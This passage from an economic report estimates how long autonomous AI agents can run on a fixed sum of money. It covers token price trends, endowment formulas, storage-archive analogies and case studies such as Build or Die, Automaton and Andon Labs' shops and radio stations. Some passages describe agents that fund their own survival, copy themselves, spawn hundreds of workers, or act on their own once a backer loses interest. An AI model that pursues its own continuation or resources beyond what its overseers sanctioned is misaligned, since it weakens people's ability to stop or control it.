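| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A shortage hits agents hardest because their requests are so long. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the chips produce a fortieth as much output as with 8,000. Even then, they could supply more than 20 million heavy agents, each needing 23 output tokens a second. That may be an underestimate, because in the calculation the chips process every request's input from scratch, and a heavy agent's requests are shorter than 128,000 tokens.

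Epoch AI expected this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed, a rough measure of demand, had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and in an outside estimate for all providers. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year. Li's later estimate of 4.6-fold growth in capacity is still less than half the growth in demand. Epoch AI warned that the comparison is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows the size of the models processing those tokens. Some of the growth may come from small models that need little computing.

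Supply can't respond quickly, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Demand from the largest users can change much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of the coding-agent work OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month.

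A shortage wouldn't affect every backer equally. Epoch AI expects the price of the best models to rise for those willing to pay, while ordinary users move to smaller models that keep improving. Prices could therefore still fall for a backer who needs only a fixed level of performance, though perhaps more slowly than before. A backer who rents GPUs would be affected first. Akash Network suggests that rents for newer GPUs could rise another 10% to 20% in 2027, but it sells computing and benefits if customers reserve early.

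Prices could also rise if sellers stopped accepting losses. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, points out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be a subsidy. Epoch AI considered shrinking profit margins as an explanation for its earlier figures and found no clear evidence for it. Open-weight models give some protection against such price increases. If DeepSeek raised its prices, other companies could still host the same model without having to recover the cost of training it, though they would still have to pay for GPUs.

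Some of the past savings are also hard to repeat. Agents on OpenRouter already get so much of their input from the cache that even perfect caching would only about halve the input price again. Developers have also made small models better by training them for longer or on the outputs of larger ones, which moves cost from running the model to training it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. If training budgets stopped growing, this source of savings would shrink. The yearly fall in prices would then probably slow toward the threefold rate that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms, or below it, since their figure includes some of the same savings.

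## How much must a backer supply, and how long does a prepaid sum last?

If prices stay flat, an agent that costs $2,000 a month today would need an endowment of $600,000 to run indefinitely, because the interest alone has to cover the bills. If prices fall fivefold a year, $14,500 would be enough, which is about seven months of today's bills. A backer who pays monthly doesn't have to predict prices, because each bill reflects the current price.

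The examples below use an agent that costs $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. Renting one H100 costs that much, based on the prices of completed deals. The same sum would pay for a steady agent on Claude Fable 5.2 through an API, with about a quarter left over.

### Paying by the month

A backer who pledges to cover the bill each month pays the agent's running cost, less anything it earns:

monthly pledge = copies × (monthly cost now × e^(−g × t) − monthly earnings per copy)

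Here t is the number of years from now, and g is the continuous rate at which the cost of the same work falls. For one agent with no earnings, the pledge changes as follows.

| Price trend | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Total over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls fivefold a year | $400 | $80 | $16 | $14,800 |
| Halves every 1.1 years | $1,065 | $567 | $302 | $32,300 |
| Flat | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $72,000 |
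| Rises 35% a year | $2,700 | $3,645 | $4,921 | $116,800 |

The 1.1-year half-life is Du's estimate for economy models, and the fivefold fall is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions. The 35% rise is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since H100 rents rose by about 50% in 2026.

Even small earnings can eventually replace the pledge if running costs keep falling. An agent that earns $200 a month reduces a $2,000 monthly pledge by only a tenth at first. If its earnings hold steady and costs halve every 1.1 years, the agent covers its own bill after three years and eight months. If costs fall fivefold each year, this takes 17 months.

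Assuming steady earnings is optimistic, though, because cheaper models also let others run agents that do the same work, so customers will probably pay less for it. If earnings fall as fast as costs, they will always cover a tenth of the bill, and the backer's pledge will never reach zero.

Ten such agents on an API need a pledge of $20,000 a month. A backer who keeps paying $2,000 a month while prices fall can run more agents each year. If costs halve every 1.1 years, the same money supports nearly two agents after one year and more than six after three. If costs fall fivefold each year, it supports five after one year and 125 after three. The agents' combined earnings may grow more slowly than their number, because identical agents compete for the same customers.

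### Paying once

Dividing the endowment by the burn rate gives the runway only if the burn rate stays the same and the money earns no interest. A more general formula uses the yearly cost at the start (c), the rate at which that cost falls (g) and the interest rate on the unspent money (r).

After t years, the agent spends money at a yearly rate of:

c × e^(−g × t)

A dollar saved today grows to e^(r × t) dollars by then, so the backer can set aside less than a dollar for each dollar of future spending. The amount needed today to cover spending at time t is:

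c × e^(−g × t) × e^(−r × t) = c × e^(−(g + r) × t)

Adding up these amounts from the start until time T gives the endowment W that lasts exactly T years:

W = c × (1 − e^(−(g + r) × T)) ÷ (g + r)

Solving for T gives the runway:

T = −ln(1 − W × (g + r) ÷ c) ÷ (g + r)

As T grows, the endowment needed approaches c ÷ (g + r) but never exceeds it. If the backer supplies at least that much, the money never runs out.

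Suppose the backer supplies $24,000, which equals one year's cost and earns 4% interest, and that costs halve every 1.1 years, so g is 0.63. Then g + r is 0.67, and W × (g + r) ÷ c is also 0.67 because W equals c. Subtracting 0.67 from 1 leaves 0.33, whose natural logarithm is −1.11. Dividing 1.11 by 0.67 gives 1.65 years, so the money lasts about 20 months.

| Price trend | g | How long $24,000 lasts | Endowment that never runs out |
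|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 35% a year | −0.30 | 10.7 months | none is large enough |
| Flat | 0 | 12.2 months | $600,000 |
| Halves every 1.55 years | 0.45 | 16.5 months | $49,000 |
| Halves every 1.1 years | 0.63 | 20 months | $35,800 |
| Falls fivefold a year | 1.61 | forever | $14,500 |
| Falls 13-fold a year | 2.56 | forever | $9,200 |

Interest and falling prices have the same effect in the formula, but prices can fall much faster than money earns interest. If costs halve every 1.1 years, cutting the interest rate from 4% to zero raises the permanent endowment only from $35,800 to $38,100. If prices stay flat, interest has to cover the agent's entire running cost, and cutting the rate from 4% to 2% doubles the endowment to $1.2 million.

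When the endowment is close to the permanent level, a small shortfall can greatly reduce how long it lasts. With the 1.1-year half-life, $30,000 lasts 2.7 years, $35,000 lasts 5.6 years and $36,000 lasts forever. The last few thousand dollars add so much time because they pay for years in which the agent costs very little.

Most of the money is spent in the first few years, so a backer with only $24,000 could leave it in the bank for a little over seven months before starting the agent. By then the yearly cost would have fallen to about $16,500 and the $24,000 would have grown to $24,600, which is enough to run the agent indefinitely. If the backer started the agent immediately, it would stop after 20 months. An agent that is already running could benefit similarly by making fewer calls while prices are high, or by pausing, since its files cost almost nothing to keep.

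Copying has the opposite effect. If the agent makes one copy of itself on the first day and both run on the $24,000, the money runs out after about seven months. That is much less than half as long as it would last a single agent, because the two spend most of it before prices have fallen.

Earnings substantially reduce the endowment an agent needs. If its costs halve every 1.1 years and it earns a steady $200 a month, it needs about $24,600 to keep running until its income covers its costs. With no income, it would need $35,800.

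### Costs that do not fall

A server for the scaffolding costs perhaps $120 a year, and better models don't make it any cheaper. To pay a fixed yearly cost f forever, the backer needs f ÷ r, which is $3,000 at 4% interest:

permanent endowment = c ÷ (g + r) + f ÷ r

The server's cost makes little difference to an agent with a short runway. If the model's price halves every 1.1 years, paying for the server shortens the $24,000 endowment's 20-month runway by about nine days. But the server becomes a larger share of the bill as the model gets cheaper. It costs more than the model after about eight years at that rate, or after just over three years if the model's price falls fivefold each year.

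For a cheap agent, the server is the main expense from the beginning. A steady agent on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses $376 worth of tokens a year. If that cost halves every 1.1 years, about $560 would pay for the tokens indefinitely, but paying for the server indefinitely would take another $3,000. The total is therefore roughly $3,600, more than four fifths of it for the server. A free host would remove the server cost for as long as the offer lasted.

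Other fixed costs can be larger. The steady agent's web searches cost $263 a year at current prices, so a backer would have to supply $6,600 to cover them. Electricity for a home PC, at $37 a month, would require $11,100. Paying someone $50 a month to spend an hour looking after the agent would require another $15,000, slightly more than the $24,000-a-year agent's tokens would require if token prices fell fivefold each year.

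Some of these costs may rise. If the server's price grows by 2% a year, paying for it forever takes $6,000 instead of $3,000. If it grows by 4% or more, no sum is enough. Wages usually rise over time too, so an agent that needs regular human help is hard to fund forever.

### Upgrading and switching

A backer who always moves to the newest model gets a better agent, but the money usually lasts no longer. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5, cost the same in September, according to *Agent in a Bottle* (2026). An agent that switched from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 and used the same number of tokens therefore cost the same to run. If prices stay constant, $24,000 lasts about a year, and funding the agent permanently takes an endowment of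 $600,000.

Even if Du's weak downward trend for flagship models is real, it would make a year's money last only about six weeks longer. Staying with the best model could instead make the money run out sooner. If an agent's bill rose as fast as the cost of running the best-scoring models on benchmarks, $24,000 would last eight months at the low end of that range (threefold a year) and less than six months at the high end (18-fold).

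Keeping an old closed model doesn't help either, since its price rarely changes. The long runways in the table therefore require an agent that can switch to a cheaper model whenever one can do its job.

The sum required also depends on how often the agent switches to a cheaper model. Suppose the price of its work falls fivefold a year, but the backer looks for a cheaper model only once a year. The first year then costs the full $24,000, less a little interest, so an endowment of $24,000 runs out after about 13 months. With continuous switching, it would last forever. To run indefinitely, the agent needs $29,100 with one switch a year, twice as much as with continuous switching, or $17,700 with a switch every three months.

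To switch this often, the agent needs scaffolding that works with models from several sellers, an account with each seller, and a set of test jobs. If the backer has lost interest, the agent also needs permission to switch on its own.

Moving to a less capable model saves more than waiting for prices to fall. At September's prices, a steady agent cost about $15,800 a year on Opus 5 and about $450 on Qwen 3.8 Flash, a small model from Alibaba. These figures assume that 90% of the input came from the cache, and they exclude charges for cache writes. At 4% interest, $11,200 would pay the Qwen bill forever, even if the price never fell again. With $24,000, a backer could run the agent on Opus 5 for about ten months and have enough left to pay for the small model's tokens indefinitely.

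That agent would keep running, but it might no longer be able to do its original job. A backer who wants the job done would therefore count the money as lasting ten months, while anyone measuring how long agents can stay active without further support would count it as lasting longer.

### When prices stop falling on schedule

The runway formula uses one rate of price decline for the whole period, but AI prices haven't fallen that steadily. Du's index of how much quality customers got for their money across many models rose about fourfold between the first and last quarters of 2024, but only 3.5% over the following year. Other measures show faster progress in 2025, so the slowdown may partly reflect Du's method. Still, a backer can't count on prices falling at the average rate in any given year.

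Early price falls save a backer the most money. If the price of the agent's work stayed flat for a year and then began falling fivefold a year, a $24,000 endowment would run out about a week after the fall began. If prices doubled in the first year and then went back to halving every 1.1 years, the permanent endowment would rise by $17,500, to $53,300. The same doubling in the fourth year would add only $2,300.

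Prices could also stop falling. Suppose they halve every 1.1 years for three years and then stay flat. The agent would then cost $3,600 a year, and a permanent endowment would have to be about $111,000 from the start. If a backer had supplied $36,000, expecting it to last forever, the money would run out after four and a half years. If prices instead fall fivefold each year for three years and then stay flat, the permanent endowment is $18,700, only $4,200 more than if they had kept falling, because the agent is already very cheap when the fall ends.

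Archivists made a similar bet on hard drives. The price of storing a byte had fallen by 30% to 40% a year for about three decades, a trend that people called Kryder's law. At that rate, keeping a file forever costs little more than keeping it for the first few years. Goldstein and Ratliff (2010), in *DataSpace*, proposed that Princeton University charge researchers once and then store their data indefinitely, under the slogan "Pay Once, Store Forever". They calculated the charge from a formula much like the one for an agent's endowment:

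total cost = first purchase ÷ (1 − (1 − D)^R)

Disk storage cost Princeton $1.81 per gigabyte. With storage prices falling 20% a year (D = 0.2) and disks replaced every four years (R = 4), the formula gave $3.07. Tape backups added $2.40, and the university rounded the total up to $6. The charge didn't include staff or buildings, which Goldstein and Ratliff thought the university should pay for separately.

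They described a 20% annual fall as conservative, although the prices Princeton had paid for two kinds of disk had fallen by only 16% and 17% a year. They expected a switch to newer technology to make up the difference. In December 2006, for example, moving to a cheaper kind of disk would have cut the cost by 65% at once. An agent that switches models likewise relies on newer technology to lower its costs.

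In 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make disk drives, and prices roughly doubled. David Rosenthal, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, reported that prices were still far above the old trend more than two years later (Rosenthal (2014), in *Talk at FAST BoF*). This was partly because progress in disk technology had already slowed before the floods. The industry now expected the density of data on a disk to improve by no more than 20% a year.

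Competition had weakened as well. Rosenthal et al. (2012) write in *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* that after a series of mergers, two companies held more than 85% of the hard drive market. Western Digital's profit margin rose from about 6% before the floods to 16% afterwards, and Seagate's rose from 3% to 37%. The fall in AI prices could slow for the same reason, since competition between sellers accounts for part of it.

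To test how much these changes mattered, Rosenthal and colleagues simulated an endowment meant to pay for 100 years of storage. Their model replaced disks when they wore out or when newer ones became cheap enough, and used interest rates from 20 years of inflation-protected US government bonds. As with the agent, a small shortfall made a large difference. When storage prices fell 25% a year, increasing the endowment by about 10% raised its chance of lasting the century from zero to 100%.

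The researchers also repeated the simulation with faster and slower price falls. The required endowment hardly changed when the rate of decline was between 30% and 40% a year. It rose quickly as the rate fell below 20%, and had doubled by the time the rate reached 10%, according to Rosenthal's 2014 talk. The simulations used a prototype that the researchers hadn't checked against real archives, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact sums.

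An agent's endowment depends heavily on how fast prices fall, even when they fall quickly. If the rate of decline, g, turned out to be half the 0.63 the backer expected, the permanent endowment would nearly double, from $35,800 to $67,600. An archive must buy its first disks at today's price, so its endowment has a minimum that faster progress can't reduce, but an agent pays as it goes and has no such minimum.

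Goldstein and Ratliff said that if they were wrong about prices, Princeton could raise the charge for new files. That works for an institution that keeps getting new customers, who can in effect help pay for the earlier ones. A single agent with one endowment has no one else to cover a shortfall.

The institution behind a permanent fund can also change its plans. Princeton opened DataSpace to its faculty in spring 2010, and Princeton University Library's *About Princeton's Research Data Repository* records that a new system replaced it in April 2024. This doesn't mean any data was lost. Princeton had promised in its original plan to move files elsewhere if the service closed, but keeping that promise required people who still cared about the files 14 years later.

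Some archivists rejected the idea of permanent price falls from the start. Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* argues that exponential growth in storage per dollar has to level off eventually, and that too many endowment plans ignore this. Token prices can't keep halving forever either. If they fell fivefold every year, the $24,000 agent would cost a quarter of a cent a year after a decade, which is hard to believe. But the size of a permanent endowment for an agent depends much more on prices over the next three or four years than on prices that far ahead, unless they stop falling while the agent is still expensive.

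Disk prices rose sharply again in 2026, this time mainly because of AI. By January, they had risen 46% on average in four months (Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months*). Western Digital's chief executive said the company had sold nearly all of its 2026 output, and that some customers had agreements lasting into 2027 or 2028 (heise online's *WD and Seagate confirm*). In September, Shanklin (2026) reported in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* that hard drives and solid-state drives had both doubled in price.

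A second shock made the shortage worse. Loynds (2026) reports in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* that Iranian missiles hit a Qatari industrial centre in March. Qatar supplies about a third of the world's helium, which high-capacity drives contain and chipmakers also need. An agent's endowment is exposed to similar shocks because the price of running the agent depends on a few industries that a war or a flood can disrupt.

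Many customers didn't benefit when storage got cheaper. Rosenthal and colleagues compared the prices of four cloud storage services at launch and in 2012. Two hadn't changed, and the others had fallen by about 3% a year, while disk prices had long been falling by at least 30% a year. Amazon charged $0.15 per gigabyte per month in 2006 and $0.125 six years later, although it introduced lower prices for very large customers.

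The researchers attributed this to the cost of leaving. A customer with 135 terabytes at Amazon would have paid $10,750 to move the data out, more than the price of a month's storage, so a competitor would have had to be much cheaper to make moving worthwhile. An agent with 50 KB of files can leave a model seller almost for free, which gives sellers a stronger reason to pass on their savings. But an agent that works well with only one seller's model is in a similar position to Amazon's customers. If the model's price fell by only 3% a year, the $24,000 agent would need an endowment of about $340,000 to run permanently.

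### Where the money sits

The formulas assume the endowment is in a safe account that pays 4% interest. An agent that controls its own funds may instead hold cryptocurrency, which lets it make payments without a bank account in a person's name. Arweave, a network that stores files permanently for a single payment, shows how an endowment held in cryptocurrency might work.

Arweave's users pay for storage in its own token, AR. Williams, Kedia and colleagues explain in *Arweave* (2023) that the price covers 20 copies of a file for 200 years at current storage costs. Most of the payment goes into an endowment that pays the owners of the computers holding the copies. If storage costs fall by 0.5% a year and the token keeps its value, the endowment never runs out. With no interest, the permanent-endowment formula also gives 200 years of current costs, since 1 ÷ 0.005 is 200. Williams and colleagues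 put the historical fall at about 38.5% a year, so the margin is very large.

An agent's backer who followed the same rule would need $4.8 million to cover 200 years of bills at $24,000 a year. Arweave can be this cautious because storing a small file costs very little to begin with. A permanent endowment for an agent looks affordable mainly because of the assumption that prices will fall quickly.

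Arweave chose its margin mainly to protect against changes in the token's price. In an article, PermaDAO, a group in Arweave's user community, simulated the endowment year by year. The endowment lasted 200 years when the token's price stayed constant and storage costs stopped falling. It lasted nearly 2,000 years when the price moved randomly by an average of 15% a year, about as much as the American stock market, and storage costs fell by about 2% a year.

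The simulation assumes that the token's gains and losses cancel out in the long run. If the token lost 90% of its value and never recovered, the endowment would cover 20 years of storage at current costs, and costs would have to fall by about 5% a year for the endowment to last forever. Nobody would be obliged to refill it, since Arweave has no foundation, according to Blockworks' *Token Transparency Arweave* (2026).

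The endowment may also have to cover a larger share of the costs in future. Under the network's rules, it pays only what transaction fees and newly created tokens don't cover. By June 2026, about 65.7 million of the maximum 66 million tokens were in circulation, so new tokens can contribute very little.

An agent's endowment usually has a much smaller margin than Arweave's. Suppose a backer supplies $36,000 in a cryptocurrency, just enough to last forever with the 1.1-year half-life, and the currency loses half its value in the first week. The remaining $18,000 lasts about a year. A later recovery may not help, because by then the agent could have spent most of its holdings at the low price. Even assets designed to be stable can fail. TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency that had stayed close to one dollar since late 2020, crashed in May 2022. Within two weeks, it and its sister token lost more than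 $50 billion in combined value.

Prepaid credit with a model seller avoids changes in a currency's value, but it usually earns no interest and buys only what that seller offers. If the seller's price stays constant, $24,000 of credit lasts one year. The same money in a bank could last forever if other sellers' prices fell fivefold a year and the agent could switch to them. The credit could also become worthless if the seller closed the account or went bankrupt. A backer who wants the agent to last is therefore better off keeping most of the money in an ordinary account and buying credit a month at a time.

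## How long have agents launched with a fixed sum lasted?

In the few cases with published figures, agents that depended on a small fixed sum ran for days or weeks. The ones that ran for months had a backer who kept paying at least part of the bill.

| | Money supplied | Earnings | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on the Build or Die platform | under $77 | not reported | less than a week, until the money ran out |
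| A vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* | $1,000 | not reported | three weeks, until its operators ended the test |
| A blogging agent, samiopenlife | $15 or $30 a day | $50 | at least 79 days |
| Four radio stations | $20 each, plus the cost of the models | about $6,000 in all | about eight months, with one station paused |
| Andon Market, a shop | $100,000, plus rent and wages | less than its tokens cost | at least five months |

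The Build or Die figures come from the platform's operator, and samiopenlife's come from the agent itself. Journalists or the companies involved reported the others.

### An agent that slows down as its money runs out

Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program from February 2026, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and makes it pay for its own server and model calls. The program includes the current balance in the agent's context on every turn and checks it on a schedule while the agent is idle. It assigns the agent to one of four tiers based on the balance.

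| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the best models and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

Suppose an agent starts with $300 and makes 720 calls a day, the rate of a steady agent, on Claude Fable 5.2. With a small server, that costs about $50 a day, so the money lasts six days. If the agent switches to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when it has $50 left and slows to 48 calls a day, the rate of a light agent, its costs fall to about 52 cents a day. The last $50 lasts 96 days, and the whole run lasts 101 days.

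The agent gets much less done in those 96 days. It makes about 4,600 model calls, compared with 3,600 in the first five days, and uses a far weaker model. The agent is supposed to find income in the critical tier, but by then it has its weakest model and can hardly afford to use it. A backer who hopes the agent will support itself would do better to have it look for customers at the start.

The switch also has to come early enough. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by an agent called Fortune Cat that runs on Conway Research's cloud service, recommends low-compute mode when the balance falls below $1. In the example above, switching then would add less than two days.

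Fortune Cat had run for more than 230 hours, or nearly ten days, and had $7.61 left. The post puts the saving from smaller models at about 90%, but it gives neither a starting sum nor any earnings, so we can't calculate how fast the agent spent money. The agent had also started 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped. The post lists running out of credit as one reason workers fail.

Conway Research's documentation describes the rules but doesn't record how long agents have lasted under them. In the week of the launch, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that nobody had yet verified whether the cloud service worked at any meaningful scale.

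### Twenty-three agents on Build or Die

Build or Die, a commercial platform, applies the same rule. According to its *Autonomous AI Agents*, the platform deducts the cost of the model, the server and everything else from each agent's deposit. A new customer gets the first $5 free. When the deposit runs out, the owner has 24 hours to add money before the agent stops for good.

The operator's undated Product Hunt launch announcement, *build or die*, reports that 13 of the first 23 agents had stopped. One of them spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week, so it spent less than $77 in total. If the 24-hour rule already applied, the owners of all 13 could have rescued them but did not.

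This count doesn't show how long agents typically last, because the operator doesn't report when each agent started or how much money it had. The ten that were still running may have been newer or better funded. The announcement describes what some agents built, including 35 browser games, but doesn't mention any revenue. One agent spent 47 cents building a service that sold trading signals for 2 cents a call, then emailed another agent to offer it. It would have needed 24 sales to get its money back. The operator also uses these stories to advertise the platform, so it has a reason to pick dramatic ones.

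Build or Die estimates that a lightly active agent on Claude Haiku, a cheaper model than Sonnet, costs $3 to $15 a month. At that rate, the free $5 would last ten days to seven weeks. The agent on Sonnet cost $330 a month, 22 times the top of the Haiku estimate.

The estimate must be for an agent that sleeps most of the time. The cheapest plan lets an agent wake every 60 seconds, and at that rate $15 would allow about 0.03 cents per wake-up over a month. That is roughly a quarter of the cost of one of the steady agent's calls on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

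### Seventy-nine days and one customer

The agent samiopenlife described its own finances in a blog post, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It had a budget of $30 a day. In its second week it built a bot for one client, who was the source of the $50. That would have paid for 40 hours of its running costs.

The total of $2,370 is exactly $30 a day for 79 days, so it is probably the agent's allowance and not a metered bill. In another post, samiopenlife describes a budget of $15 a day, which would have come to $1,185 over the same period.

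The agent had trouble earning partly because it kept losing access to customers. It published on dev.to, a site for programmers, for about 30 days before the site banned its account. Zenn, a similar Japanese site, suspended it. The agent reports that neither site gave a reason. A marketplace where agents compete for jobs rejected all its bids. Fortune Cat, which also published on dev.to, warns that posting more than two articles a day there leads to a ban. An agent that plans to support itself with small online payments therefore depends on websites that can close its account at any time, and many of them don't want large amounts of machine-written text.

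None of this stopped the agent, because someone kept renewing its daily budget. It was still running when it published the post, so the figures are better evidence of how long a backer will keep paying than of how long a fixed sum lasts.

Both samiopenlife and Fortune Cat wrote while they still had money, and both posts end by asking readers for more. Accounts like these probably make agents seem to last longer than they do, because an agent that runs out of money after three days is unlikely to publish anything about it.

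### Shops, a café and four radio stations

Most of the better-documented cases involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. Its first such business was a small shop in Anthropic's office, run by a version of Claude. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The Decoder reports that the agent's net worth fell between 13 March and 17 April 2025, as it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to anyone who argued for them. Anthropic concluded that the agent had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

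Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures largely ended the shop's loss-making weeks. But Anthropic doesn't report what the models cost to run, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

The model costs could easily have exceeded the profit. By the second phase, three agents worked on the business: the shopkeeper, a manager and a designer of branded clothing. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, running three agents steadily would cost about $2,300 a month. Partway through one quarter, the manager agent wrote in a message that the shop's revenue for that quarter was about $2,650, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

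At the *Wall Street Journal*, another version of the agent started with $1,000, and its team ended the test after three weeks, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. The newspaper's reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls. A runway calculated from token prices would not account for such losses, so an agent that can buy other things or give them away can use up its starting sum much faster than its model bill suggests.

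In Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each received $20 to run a station and make a profit. Barrett Media (2026) put their combined revenue at a few hundred dollars over roughly six months. The $20 can't have covered the cost of running the models, since it would have paid for only about 11 hours of a steady agent on Opus. Andon Labs presumably paid that cost separately.

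Revenue rose after Andon Labs publicised the stations in May and thousands of people tuned in. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with ChatGPT's help, relays company figures showing that the four stations earned about $5,700 from 14 May to 7 July. Claude's station earned $2,662 of that, or about $49 a day, slightly more than the $43 a day that a steady agent on Opus would cost.

This is the closest any of these agents seems to have come to paying for itself. But a station that talks around the clock may use far more tokens than a steady agent, and some listeners tuned in out of curiosity about the experiment. The agents also tended to spend their income on more songs as soon as they got it, so they built up no reserve. Andon Labs eventually paused the station run by xAI's Grok because its broadcasts had become so poor.

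The largest fixed sum went to Luna, an agent based on Claude that runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease in spring 2026. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. It spent about $13,000 in the first few weeks, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In September, Slashdot quoted a local reporter who found that $60,000 was left after five months and that revenue was far below the cost of the agent's tokens.

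Luna's balance therefore fell by an average of $8,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining $60,000 would last another seven and a half months. The whole sum would last just over a year, about a third of the length of the lease.

But the shop may stay open after the $100,000 is gone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the shop's backers will cover rent and operations for three years, whether or not it makes a profit. Andon Labs also employs the staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). The shop's survival therefore depends much more on these commitments than on Luna's sales.

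Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a better start, taking in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700, or more than $330 a day) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days its agent's tokens cost at least as much as the customers spent. Nine purchases at $6 each, for example, would bring in $54, about what a steady agent on Fable costs per day. A backer who had based the endowment on the first two weeks' income would have supplied far too little.

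### Did falling prices make any of the runs longer?

None of these accounts describes a run that lasted longer because prices fell, and most of the runs were too short for falling prices to matter. If the price of the agents' work had been falling 13-fold a year, the average rate in Roodman and Bye's data, and the agents had always switched to the cheapest suitable model, enough money for a week would have lasted about four hours longer. The $2,370 that samiopenlife reports spending would have lasted 115 days instead of 79.

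The operators mostly wanted better results, so they paid for better models and more calls. Anthropic moved its shopkeeper from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and added the manager and clothing designer agents. Some of the extra calls were useless. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the manager and shopkeeper had exchanged messages all night, including some about "eternal transcendence".

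Fortune Cat is the only one of these agents reported to have saved money on its model, which it did by choosing a smaller one. At December's list prices, samiopenlife's $2,370 would pay for both a steady agent on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a small server for nearly five years, though the agent might earn less than $50 in that time.
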